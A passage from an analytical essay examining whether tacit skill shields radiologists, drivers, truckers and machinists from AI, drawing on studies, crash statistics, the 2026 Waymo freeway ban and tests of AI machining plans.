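For most of the decade, AI products were too narrow to replace radiologists. Gans quotes Mousa's explanation that most models look for one finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. This explains much of why AI hadn't replaced radiologists by 2025, but it gives us less reason to expect the same in the future now that one model can look for 146 findings.

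Interpreting images is also only part of a radiologist's job, and takes up 36 per cent of their time, according to a figure Slashdot quotes from Mousa's article. Radiologists supervise examinations, advise other doctors and teach, and some carry out operations guided by scans. Herpfer argues that when AI takes over one task, doctors spend more time on the others.

A rough calculation shows that this cannot be the whole explanation. If AI did all the reading, a hospital with 100 radiologists would have work for 64. American radiologists' caseloads grew by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025, and if their work other than reading grew as fast, the hospital would still need only 80. Employment grew because AI was doing nowhere near all the reading, and because an ageing population and wider insurance cover increased demand for scans. AI may have added to that demand, since some tools have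 made scans cheaper and quicker to produce.

The law and the insurance system also protect radiologists' jobs. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurance programmes, pay for the reading of a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final judgement. Nobody knows who would be liable if a machine missed a disease. Gans adds that private insurers are wary of automated diagnosis because one faulty model could harm many patients, and that a company has to seek new approval if it retrains its model.

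People disagree about how much these rules hold back. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that they could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI. A commentary in AuntMinnie quotes him and argues that AI isn't ready to do so on any meaningful scale. Neither source is neutral, since Katz has a wage bill to cut and AuntMinnie is a trade publication for radiology. RADAR's results support Katz's claim on some scans, but the chatbots' overconfident mistakes are evidence that AI isn't ready.

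### Two experts who cannot explain themselves

Even a very accurate AI is hard to work with. In Knowable Magazine, the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz imagines an AI that finds 95 per cent of lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer, while radiologists find 90 per cent. Out of 1,000 nodules, the AI misses 50 and the radiologist misses 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, they both miss only 5 of the same nodules, so together they could find 995. If the radiologist also misses all 50 that the AI misses, together they find only 950, the same number as the AI alone.

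A radiologist gets the full benefit of an AI's advice only by accepting it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In an experiment with professional radiologists, the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found in 2023 that AI predictions did not consistently improve their diagnoses. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgment, and did not account for the overlap in the evidence behind the two. The economists concluded that it would usually be better to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, not both. In MASAI, no case went to the AI alone, and its score decided only whether one radiologist or two would read a mammogram.

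Trusting the AI too much is also dangerous. Knowable Magazine cites a study in which even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately after seeing an incorrect AI prediction. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an experiment in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with help from language models. One model was right 76 per cent of the time and the other 27 per cent, according to RT Medical, and both wrote fluent explanations. Experience still helped, since expert readers had about twice the odds of handling the advice well.

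This explanation has the clearest link to tacit skill. Radiologists cannot fully explain how they read a scan, and a neural network's readings can't be fully explained either, so when the two disagree there are no reasons to compare. Charles Kahn, who edits a journal on AI in radiology, describes wondering whether the AI has made a mistake or detected something too subtle for a person to see. This difficulty doesn't necessarily protect radiologists, because if they and the AI work badly together, a hospital might one day leave some scans to the AI alone.

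The rest of the job also requires tacit skill, such as guiding an instrument through the body or telling a patient bad news. That work was probably safe from the AI of the past decade, but employment figures can't show that tacitness was the reason, because hardly any of these products were designed to do it. Early products were narrow mostly because of the cost of marking scans. RADAR avoided that cost, even though radiologists had become no better at explaining how they read scans. The payment rules and the demand for scans have nothing to do with tacit skill.

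AI may also weaken the skill it draws on. Xiao Wenbo, head of radiology at the Zhejiang hospital, told 新智元 that junior doctors with AI can write reports almost as good as a senior colleague's, but return to their old level without it. Xiao wants them to read each scan themselves, then consult the AI. The Decoder cites a Polish study of doctors performing colonoscopies, which use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. After the doctors got used to AI, their detection rate without it fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

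### Is radiology a good guide to other jobs?

One objection to citing radiologists as proof that AI will not take people's jobs, as people often do, is that few workers have so much protection. A company can dismiss its illustrators and use AI-generated pictures without anyone's permission. An American hospital that replaced its radiologists with AI would lose its Medicare payments for reading scans and might face lawsuits that its insurer would not cover. Radiology also has rising demand and a limited supply of new recruits, a combination few occupations share.

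Gans still thinks radiology is informative, and compares it to a canary in a coal mine. The bird may die for reasons other than gas, but if it lives, the miners can be fairly confident that the air is safe. Radiology looked more exposed to AI than almost any other profession because it has digital images and clear right answers, yet radiologists are thriving. Herpfer also sees a general lesson in radiology, because most complex jobs consist of many tasks and AI may take over only some of them.

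That part of the reply is persuasive, since a lawyer or an engineer also does many things that a test of one task would miss. The canary argument is weaker. Radiologists' employment can serve as a warning for other workers only if both groups are similarly exposed to AI, and the payment rules gave radiologists protection of their own. AI also posed little threat to them for most of the decade, because no product could read a whole scan. Models that can do so for the abdomen arrived only in 2026, too late to have affected the employment figures.

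A better test would be a health system that paid the same for a reading whether or not a doctor took part, and that could use a model as good as RADAR for most types of scan. If it kept hiring radiologists as fast as before, rising demand and the rest of their work would be enough to protect their jobs. If it hired far fewer, the payment rules would explain more of the American figures than radiologists' skills would.

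## Do rare situations keep driving out of reach of machines?

Polanyi used driving as an example of a skill that no amount of theory can replace, and economists made it a standard case of work that computers could not do. In 2004, Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules for a left turn against oncoming traffic. Driverless taxis now make that turn every day, so people who doubt that machines can drive now argue that learning systems will be right on average but miss many of the most important exceptions. Autor reported in 2014 that some computer scientists suspected this.

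### From the desert races to paid rides

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2004 | In the first desert race held by DARPA, the American defence research agency, no vehicle reaches the eighth mile |
| October 2005 | Five vehicles finish DARPA's second desert race, over 132 miles, and Stanford University's wins |
| November 2007 | Six vehicles finish DARPA's Urban Challenge on a closed air base, sharing the streets with human drivers |
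| 2009 | Google starts the self-driving car project that later becomes the company Waymo |
| 2010 | Google announces that its cars have driven on public roads |
| 2020 | Waymo opens a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix |
| 2022 to 2024 | Waymo expands to San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin |
| November 2025 | Waymo starts taking passengers on freeways in California |
| November 2026 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

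In 2004, Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine writing rules that would let a machine turn left across oncoming traffic. How long their doubt held up depends on the standard. If a demonstration is enough, it lasted three years. Vehicles had to make that turn to qualify for the 2007 race, and their engineers managed it largely with hand-written rules, such as waiting for a gap of a set number of seconds. The rules were good enough for a closed course with well-behaved drivers.

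A paid service in mapped cities took 16 years. The third standard, driving anywhere a person can, is still unmet after 22 years. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by an American road safety institute that insurers fund, cars that can drive under all conditions "do not yet exist". Anyone who read the 2004 passage as "never" was wrong within three years, but someone who took it as career advice and drove a taxi for the next decade was in no danger of being replaced by a machine.

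### How a driverless car makes a left turn

The car first has to detect what is around it. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses) scan the street many times a second. Neural networks trained on labelled recordings turn these signals into a list of objects, such as a cyclist 20 metres ahead. The software also compares the scan with a stored map to determine where the car is and where to expect lanes, stop lines and traffic lights.

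Another learned model then predicts what each road user will do over the next few seconds. Nobody has to label its training examples, because a recording of a cyclist also shows what the cyclist did next. Driving is therefore one of the few physical skills that produce large amounts of their own training data.

Finally, the software compares possible paths for the car and picks the one with the lowest expected cost. In a simple version,

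expected cost = delay + (probability of conflict × cost of conflict)

Suppose an oncoming car is signalling that it will turn off before it reaches the junction. Waiting for it carries a penalty of 5. Turning at once carries no penalty if the other car turns off, but if it comes straight on, both cars have to brake hard, and the engineers have set the penalty for that at 100. If the model gives a 20 per cent chance that the car will come straight on, turning at once has an expected penalty of 20, so the software waits. When the other car begins to slow, the chance falls to 2 per cent and the expected penalty to 2, so the taxi turns. Human drivers also use this slight slowing as a cue, and few could say how much slowing is enough. The model has learnt a figure for it from recordings. Newer systems also use learned models for more of the planning.

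People also help from a distance. Waymo says a car can ask a human agent for more information when a situation is unusual or hard to interpret. In February 2026 the company told US senator Ed Markey that about 70 of these agents were on duty at any given time. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the agents' role matters. "It is not autonomous driving," he says in Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), and calls it highly automated instead.

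### Learned skill or prepared streets?

Autor likened the Google car of 2014 to a train on invisible tracks, and Waymo's cars still travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, according to analysts quoted by Quartz (2026). Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo enters each new city in steps, with trials on closed courses and then phased testing on public roads. A person can drive a hire car in an unfamiliar town without this preparation.

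But Waymo's cars also do well where much depends on what other people do, which a map can't show. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same places would have been in 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. Its cars were in 15. For crashes that injured pedestrians, the estimate for human drivers is 93, and Waymo's cars were in 7. The smallest reduction, from 169 to 88, is in crashes where one vehicle runs into the back of another, which the car in front can do little to prevent.

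These figures are hard to explain by maps alone. They also count against the sociologists' view that a left turn depends on local customs that people can learn only from inside a community. But crash figures don't measure whether driving follows those customs, and a taxi that hesitates at every junction may be safe but still frustrate the drivers behind it.

Waymo doesn't fit the usual pattern of environmental control either. Kiva rebuilt the warehouse for its robots, but Waymo chooses which streets to use without changing them. Its driving is best described as a learned skill that works within chosen limits, with people on call.

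### What the safety figures measure

Sataua reports that by November 2026 Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Over 271 million driverless miles to the end of June, its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They were in 95 per cent fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, about 3 compared with an expected 58 for human drivers.

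Waymo produced these figures itself, but independent researchers have found much the same. IIHS compared about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 with human driving in the same four cities. Companies have to report minor scrapes that private motorists would not, so the researchers first removed every incident that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes by driverless Waymo cars, where human drivers would have had about 200. The Waymo cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The results varied widely by city, with 76 per cent fewer crashes of all kinds in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

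A low crash rate is an imperfect measure of driving skill. The human average includes people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a mediocre driver who never did any of these things would also beat it. Waymo can't compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers because there are no data on how many miles such people drive. The existing comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of the cities in it has much snow. Reimer adds that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so many of the miles were driven by versions that are no longer on the road.

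### How an average can hide the exceptions

Serious crashes are rare, so the figures test the fallback claim to some extent. If Waymo's cars regularly hurt people badly when something strange happened, there would be more than three serious crashes. But deaths are rarer still, at a little over one per 100 million miles on American roads, and Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to say whether its cars cause fewer of them.

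Waymo argues that its cars drive millions of miles a week, so events that are rare for one person happen to the fleet regularly. This is true of some events. Whether it is true of most depends on how many different kinds there are. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of strange event, and each happens once in a billion miles. A driver would meet one of them every 100,000 miles, or about once in seven or eight years. In 271 million miles the fleet would have met about 2,700, but the chance of its having met any particular kind would be only

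1 − *e*^(−0.271) ≈ 0.24

About three times in four, the next strange event would be of a kind that no car in the fleet had recorded. Learning from examples works for such an event only if what the system learned from other strange events carries over to it. If all the strange events were of one kind, the cars would have recorded it 2,700 times, and learning from examples should work well.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes both sorts of event. In one crash report, a pickup truck fell off a bridge near a Waymo. In another, from Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager opened the door of a Waymo travelling at 35 miles an hour and got out. The car braked hard but ran over the teenager's foot at 4 miles an hour, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. The software practises emergency braking constantly, but it doesn't practise what to do when the car has stopped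 on somebody's foot, which most people would work out at once.

### Two incidents on the freeway

On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo on Highway 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars running a traffic break, in which police hold back all the lanes behind them. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. According to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the department called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working.

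Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. It has stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere while it investigates, but still tests on freeways with specialists at the wheel. It had offered the rides in only five of its operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The same thing had happened in May, when cars entered construction zones. Waymo paused its freeway rides then too, made corrections and gradually brought the rides back from late July. The ban will last until the company shows that its latest corrections work.

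In his paper, Autor gave only two examples of what would defeat the Google car: an unexpected detour, and a police officer directing traffic where the map showed a signal. Twelve years later, two closely similar situations, a construction closure and a police traffic break, took Waymo off the freeway. With only two examples, he can't have been right simply by listing every possible difficulty. He correctly predicted which situations would stay difficult, but construction is too common to call rare.

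The match is weaker evidence about why rare situations are difficult. Autor expected the car to notice such changes and hand over to a person. In November the cars carried on, so either the software did not recognise what was in front of it or it chose the wrong response. It is also unclear whether tacit knowledge was missing. "Stay out of closed lanes" and "do not overtake police who are holding back traffic" are rules that any learner can recite. A driver does need an unwritten skill to recognise an untidy row of cones at speed, but machines have learnt that kind of skill elsewhere from plenty of examples. Waymo has few freeway miles to learn from compared with its miles on city streets, but the corrections made in May failed, which suggests that the problem is not simple.

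The incidents also don't show that the cars usually fail at roadworks. Nobody has published how many closures they passed correctly, or how often human drivers mistakenly enter the same ones. The city streets where Waymo still operates also have plenty of roadworks and police officers. The regulator judged whether a repeated mistake was acceptable near people working on foot beside fast traffic, and a car that performs very well on average can fail that standard.

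### Trucks

Forecasters once expected trucks to drive themselves before cars did, because freeways have no pedestrians or junctions and so seemed easier. They gave less weight to speed. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a vehicle at 65 miles an hour needs almost seven times as far to brake as one at 25, and a loaded truck needs even further. Software driving on a freeway therefore has to recognise a closed lane from much further away.

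The sociologist Karen Levy collected the forecasts of the time in *RoboTruckers*, a 2021 draft chapter. A 2016 White House report forecast that automation would threaten or substantially alter 1.3 to 1.7 million truck-driving jobs. Goldman Sachs predicted that losses would eventually reach about 300,000 jobs a year. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, expected demand for drivers in the United States and Europe to fall by 50 to 70 per cent by 2030. Frey and Osborne had given truck driving a 79 per cent chance of automation within two decades.

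Demonstrations encouraged such forecasts. In 2016 an automated truck carried 50,000 cans of Budweiser 120 miles across Colorado, with a safety driver on board and nine escort vehicles. In May 2025 the company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel, but within weeks it put an observer back in the cab at the truck manufacturer's request. The number of heavy-truck drivers in the United States rose from about 1.9 million in 2016 to about 2.2 million in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. For the forum's forecast to come true, demand would have to halve in the four years that remain. The White House report's forecast is hard to prove wrong, because it gave no date and "substantially altered" could describe almost any job.

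Karen Levy expected trucking to automate gradually rather than suddenly, and has been right so far. She pointed partly to public fear and to the federal trucking rules, which run to about 600 pages and assume that somebody is in the cab. She also cited Polanyi, arguing that robots might never fully grasp the local customs of the road. Waymo's record at intersections makes that argument look weaker than it did in 2021. Her account of the rest of the job has held up better. Truckers inspect the vehicle twice a day, secure the load, keep food at the right temperature, make repairs, deal with customers and often unload the freight themselves. Much of this work is explicit enough to go on a checklist, but even a truck that drove itself perfectly would be physically unable to do it.

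## Does physical work such as machining resist for its own reasons?

Like truckers securing their loads, machinists do some of their work by hand, and they also rely on eye and ear. They make metal parts on lathes, which spin the metal against a cutting tool, and milling machines, which spin the tool against the metal. Computers have guided these machines since the 1950s, so machining gives a longer record than driving or radiology of which parts of a craft automation takes over.

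### One brass part

In *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (April 2025), Adam Karvonen describes a brass part that most machinists would consider routine. It is a rod three-sixteenths of an inch across and more than ten times as long, with delicate threads, two flat faces cut into its sides and small holes drilled across it. Karvonen is an AI researcher who has also machined prototype parts for rocket engines.

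The drawing gives the dimensions but not the order of the cuts. The order matters because each cut removes metal that might have supported the part during the next. Machinists would usually shape the rod on a lathe, then mill the flats and drill the holes. They also need to hold it without crushing the threads or covering a place that still needs cutting.

A rod this thin may bend away from the tool. It may also vibrate against the tool, which machinists call chatter and can often hear. If a clamp holds one end, the rod bends by

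*b* = 64*FL*³ / (3π*Ed*⁴)

where *F* is the sideways force of the tool, *L* is the distance from the clamp to the tool, *E* is the stiffness of the metal and *d* is the diameter. Textbooks recommend several light cuts, which keep *F* small. Karvonen describes a trick that mentors teach instead, which is to start with a bar three-quarters of an inch thick and cut it to its final diameter in one deep pass. The tool then always pushes against thick bar. Four times the diameter makes the bar 4⁴, or 256, times as stiff, and the deeper cut doesn't increase the force by anything like as much.

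Karvonen explained the trick in only a few sentences. Collins would call it relational knowledge, which is missing from the manuals only because nobody has added it.

The tool also wears as it cuts. In *Social choice in machine design*, the historian David Noble (1979) quotes an operator who describes cutters wearing imperceptibly until a slot is half a thousandth of an inch too small, and castings that spring out of shape when unclamped. In the operator's words, "Drills run. End mills walk. Machines creep." Machinists correct for wear by adjusting the offset, a setting for the distance between the tool's actual edge and where the program assumes it is.

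| Step | What a handbook gives | What machinists learn by practice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering the cuts | Rough cuts before finishing cuts | Which metal to leave until last so that the part stays stiff |
| Holding the part | Types of clamp | How hard to grip soft brass |
| Cutting | Recommended speeds | Which change in sound means trouble |
| Correcting for wear | Expected tool life | When this particular cutter needs a new offset |

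### Copying the machinist's hands

After the Second World War, engineers tried to automate machine tools without losing the ability to make many different parts. General Electric and a few smaller firms developed a system called record-playback in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made the first part in the usual way while a device recorded the machine's movements on magnetic tape. When the tape was played back, the machine repeated the movements and cut another part, accurate to within a thousandth of an inch.

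This system captured skill that nobody had put into words. Noble (2011), in *Forces of Production*, a reissue of his 1984 history, reports that the tape recorded even the small adjustments for wear that machinists made without thinking. But on playback, the machine repeated those adjustments whether or not the tool was worn. Because the tape held only a machinist's movements on one occasion, the machine could not respond to a different piece of metal or a warmer day.

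Numerical control worked from the drawing, so no machinist had to make the cut first. A programmer described the part as geometry, worked out a path for the tool and broke it into coded instructions. Suppose the tool must cut in a straight line to a point 30 millimetres across and 40 millimetres up, at 100 millimetres a minute. The line is 50 millimetres long, so the cut takes half a minute, and the controller moves the tool at 60 millimetres a minute across and 80 up. The inventor John Parsons had the idea while making parts for helicopter rotor blades, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated a working machine in 1952.

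Numerical control beat record-playback, which survived mainly in robotics. The US Air Force spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959, and paid for more than 100 of the machines. It wanted complicated aircraft parts that nobody could cut by hand, so there was no machinist's performance to record. Record-playback also introduced small errors during both recording and playback.

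Noble gives more weight to managers' desire to control how fast machinists worked. An engineer who saw the General Electric system asked for a machine that would "do what we say, not what we do". According to the Society for the History of Technology, Noble's book had a polarised reception. In an exchange of letters in the New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, who ran a company selling software to machine shops, and the journalist James Fallows both questioned how far his account applied. Kuttner wrote that aerospace-style bureaucracies made up fewer than 10 per cent of numerical control installations. Fallows admired the history but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably takes away workers' skill.

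Whatever the managers' motives, a machine could now cut parts without anyone working out how a machinist moved the handles. This counts against the view that tacit skill is a lasting barrier and supports Susskind's argument that machines can follow rules of their own. Record-playback gives only weak support to the view that machines learn tacit skill from examples, because a tape holds one example and the machine cannot generalise from it.

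But machinists had to stay beside the new machines. Many firms put unskilled people on them and soon changed their minds, because someone had to correct for wear, rough castings and programming errors. Operators also adjusted the cutting speed, sometimes to improve the part and sometimes to slow the work down. Some managers locked the speed dials to prevent this, then found that the machines couldn't produce good parts without the adjustments. In 1979, less than 2 per cent of American machine tools used numerical control.

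Programmers had automated the tool's path, which follows from geometry, but not the response to sound, vibration and wear, partly because the machines could not detect most of these signs. This fits the view that data, bodies and feedback matter more than tacitness.

### Three tests of AI planning

Karvonen gave AI models the drawing and dimensions of the brass part and asked for a detailed plan for making it on a lathe and a milling machine. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including o1-pro and Claude 3.7, never described the part reasonably well. They missed the flats or invented holes running along its length. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the features in about a quarter of its attempts, but always missed the rounded corners of the flats, which determine the size of cutter a machinist needs.

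Gemini's plans were still full of physical mistakes. They didn't account for the risk of bending, and when Karvonen asked about chatter, Gemini suggested pushing a support against the rod's free end. That is a common remedy for long parts, but the pressure could make such a thin brass rod bow. Another plan called for clamping one end of the rod in a block, then rotating the block to drill a hole in that same end, which would still have been inside the clamp.

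Missing the single deep cut is a gap in craft knowledge, but trying to drill through the clamp isn't, because anyone who can picture the set-up can say why it won't work. Karvonen attributes the failures mainly to a lack of data. Software engineers leave code and records of every change, whereas machinists leave a finished part and seldom write down the choices that produced it. The test used one part, with Karvonen as the only judge, but he has repeated it with newer models. In 2026 he found that they saw the part somewhat better, but that even Claude Fable 5 showed little or no progress in working out how to hold and cut it.

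Machining facts that people have written down, which can be looked up without tacit skill, are much easier for AI. Hoang, Gorsich and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models*, used software to extract facts from handbooks and data sheets and pass the relevant ones to a small language model. On 155 questions about matters such as tool sizes and cutting speeds, the small model matched the accuracy of the much larger GPT-4o. To illustrate what can go wrong without these facts, they show a model recommending an 8-millimetre drill for a quarter-inch thread, which would make the hole wider than the screw.

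Amodo, an engineering company, ran a more systematic test of planning in 2026, described in *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*. Andy, one of Amodo's founders, gave several models drawings of two parts to make on a lathe. The models had to choose from a list of stock and tools and set out each operation in a fixed format. A program then checked 30 to 50 details of each plan, such as whether rough cuts came before finishing cuts.

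The models usually got the order right and aimed for the middle of the permitted range of sizes. Every model also avoided a bar Andy had included that was long enough for the part but left only 5 millimetres for holding it and cutting it off. But their plans sometimes left out supporting the free end or resetting the position readout, although the models had done both correctly in other attempts. They produced some working plans for the first part and none for the second, more complicated one. Asking them to review their own plans made no difference, even with 20 lines of hints.

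A plan usually has to be completely right, because one early mistake can spoil every later cut. If a model gets each of 40 independent details right 98 per cent of the time, about 45 per cent of its plans (0.98⁴⁰) will have no mistakes. Andy's results are more encouraging than Karvonen's, but Andy's task was easier, since it needed only a lathe and the models chose from supplied lists.

The third test does not require a language model to do geometry. *MillBill* (November 2026), by researchers in Moscow and Innopolis, describes a system in which the language model Qwen3.8-27B chooses operations, tools and cutting speeds by revising a standard plan. Other software calculates the tool's path, simulates the cut and reports where the result differs from the design. The model can then revise the plan, and the system keeps the best of up to three versions.

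The geometric software also selects which sides to cut from. A cutter's holder is wider than the cutter, so the cutter may not reach the bottom of a deep, narrow pocket even if the bottom is visible from above. For each point, the software compares the height of the surrounding metal with the length of the available cutters. When the researchers allowed cutting from only one side, MillBill's score fell from 97.4 to 66.4 per cent.

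They tested it on 100 parts from an online library and compared it with agents that wrote their own geometry programs. The score was the share of the part's surface within 0.1 millimetres of the design after simulated cutting.

| System | Average share of surface within 0.1 mm |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, writing its own programs | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, writing its own programs | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing its own programs | 94.3% |
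| MillBill without the language model | 97.0% |
| MillBill | 97.4% |

Qwen alone did worse than leaving the metal uncut, and its score covers only the 82 parts on which its programs could be scored. In MillBill, Qwen added only 0.4 points to what the geometric software achieved with the standard plan. Most of the skill this test measures was therefore explicit enough for programmers to write down.

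MillBill's lead over GPT-6 Astra is also smaller than it looks. The Astra agent got no feedback from the simulator, and MillBill scored 95.6 per cent when limited to one version. At the stricter tolerance of 0.05 millimetres, Astra scored slightly higher, at 90.2 per cent to MillBill's 89.3.

A high score doesn't mean a customer would accept the part. A part with 200 square centimetres of surface scores 98 per cent if its only mistake is a misplaced hole with 4 square centimetres of wall, but it would still be scrapped. Hoang and colleagues say aerospace parts must often be accurate to 5 micrometres, a tenth of the stricter tolerance. The simulation also leaves out clamping, bending, vibration and wear, so it could not have detected the worst mistakes in Karvonen's test.

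In *The hidden bottleneck holding back American manufacturing isn’t machines — it’s knowledge*, Theo Saville (2026) writes that his company, CloudNC, speeds up the programming of machine tools in hundreds of American factories. This is a vendor's claim, and he gives no figures for the time saved or for how often the programs work without correction. He also says the software took ten years to build and may never be complete.

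### At the machine

All three tests end with a plan or a simulation, so somebody must still clamp the metal, notice when a cut is going badly and decide whether to stop. American Machinist's *Do Not Let AI Erase CNC Apprenticeships* (2026), an opinion article by the consultant Gleb Tsipursky, argues that people learn this work gradually, from broken tools and bad finishes. Two machines of the same model can behave differently, and experienced machinists may notice a process drifting before an inspection shows a fault.

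Some of what machinists respond to is easy to record. Engineers have long used microphones to detect chatter, which is a vibration, and sensors can measure the force on a tool. In 1979 Noble found that systems meant to correct automatically for wear and rough castings were still experimental. In 2025 Hoang and colleagues wrote that mainstream planning software still didn't take in measurements of force, vibration or heat, so experts had to adjust the settings.

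Tsipursky wants shops to record the reason whenever a senior programmer overrules an AI's plan, so that apprentices can learn from it. The same records could train the next AI. They would be most useful if they also included the machine's sensor readings from the time, because the programmer may not mention the sound that prompted the decision.

### Robot hands and missing touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues that touch is the main thing missing from attempts to teach robots manual skill. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he criticises companies that expect humanoid robots to learn from videos of people working. A video shows where fingers go but not what they feel, and a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. When researchers numbed a person's fingertips, lighting a match became slow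 and clumsy, although the person could still see.

Brooks adds that speech and image recognition relied on decades of work on how to capture and store sound and pictures. Engineers have no comparable tradition for touch, so they can't just collect more touch data as they collected more text. This claim is about data and sensors rather than tacitness, because a robot would still lack a sense of touch even if a worker could put every sensation into words.

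In November 2025 Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, introduced π\*0.6, a model that controls two robot arms using cameras and joint positions, without a sense of touch. People first guided robots through tasks by remote control, much as machinists had guided record-playback machines, and the model learned from many such recordings. It then practised, with people stepping in to correct some mistakes. The company reported that this practice more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. The robots made espresso, assembled cardboard boxes and folded laundry. On most of the tasks, more than 90 per cent of attempts succeeded.

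These are the company's own results, and the tasks allow far more error than machining, since a box still closes if one flap is a millimetre out. Brooks was right that videos lack information about touch, but robots evidently need less of it for some household and packing work than his argument suggests.

General-purpose language models do much worse when they control an arm directly. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026, published by Anthropic) tested several models with a simulated arm on kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. The models received force-sensor readings from the gripper and pictures, and chose each movement of the hand. The best, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5 per cent of the tasks, and many models completed none. The simulator paused while the models were thinking, so slowness does not explain the low scores.

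Missing touch data does not explain these failures well, since the models had force readings. Mythos Preview had trouble working out where things were. Its success on ten of the tasks rose from 6 to 32 per cent when it could move a red cross over the camera image to find out what object was there and how far away it was.

The models also did far better when they supervised MolmoAct, a separate robot model that turns images and instructions into arm movements. But on familiar tasks, MolmoAct did better alone than when any of them supervised it, because they overruled good movements. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete alone, it succeeded a significant number of times when Mythos Preview supervised it. A language model may be more useful for detecting that a practised movement has failed than for making it.

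Being able to practise without penalty is not enough either. *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* (Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach, 2026) describes simulated building tasks in which dropping a block does no harm. One task is to balance two cubes side by side on top of a third to make a T. Each cube is 4 centimetres wide, so the centre of each upper cube is 2 centimetres to the side of the lower cube's centre, exactly above its edge, and the slightest nudge makes it fall. Turning the lower cube by 45 degrees makes the upper cubes stable, because its corners then reach 2.8 centimetres from its centre, past the centres of the upper cubes.

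Claude Opus 4.6 had three attempts and kept a written summary of the lessons from each, but it continued to stack the cubes in the obvious way and never tried turning the lower one. Ghugare and colleagues think such agents' main weakness is that they rarely experiment and always choose the action that seems most likely to finish the task immediately. The robot could already grip and turn cubes, and the agent had their exact positions, so better hands or a sense of touch would probably not have helped.

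### Picking and windshields since 2014

Autor's two examples of handling work that machines could not do in 2014 were picking goods in a warehouse and replacing a broken windshield. Robots now do some of the picking. In May 2025 Amazon introduced Vulcan, a robot with force sensors that puts goods into crowded fabric shelves and takes them out. Amazon says the robot can handle about three-quarters of the types of item in its warehouses, at speeds comparable to its workers', and that it calls a person when it can't move something.

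Amazon is describing its own robot in its own warehouses, but its engineers also published details. In *Stow* (2025), Hudson and colleagues report that the shelf-filling system had put away more than 500,000 items in a working warehouse, packing them as fast and as tightly as people do. It uses a flat blade to push the other items aside and small conveyor belts to slide the new one into the gap, rather than imitating a hand. Vulcan supports Brooks's point that touch matters, because its force sensors help it avoid crushing things. It also shows that engineers can sometimes supply enough touch for a job without reproducing the hand's 17,000 touch receptors.

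Replacing a windshield is still a job for technicians. They cut out the old glass, clean the frame without damaging it, deal with any rust and fit the new glass by eye and feel. The job has grown because many recent cars have a camera behind the windshield, which technicians also have to recalibrate.

Workers would find it difficult to explain either skill fully, so tacitness doesn't account for the different outcomes. Amazon moves huge numbers of items through similar buildings, where it can record every attempt and a dropped toothbrush costs little. Windshield technicians work on many models of car, often in a customer's driveway, and a mistake can ruin an expensive windshield. The comparison suggests that data and the cost of trials matter more than tacitness, although removing a bonded windshield may also need more dexterity.

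### Which obstacles matter most?

Touch is probably essential for some work and unnecessary for much of the rest. With a fingertip, machinists can feel a ridge of about a thousandth of an inch that no video would show. But Physical Intelligence's robots manage without touch sensors, and the language models in Anthropic's tests failed even though they had them.

The cost of trials is a more general obstacle in machining. Karvonen caused thousands of dollars' worth of damage as a beginner, and says a single mistake can cost hundreds of thousands. Employers accept this because an apprentice learns from relatively few mistakes, whereas a learning system may need far more. Mistakes in simulation are free, but a program can learn only about the effects that the simulator includes. Training in MillBill's simulator would not teach a program to clamp a part securely, because parts never move there.

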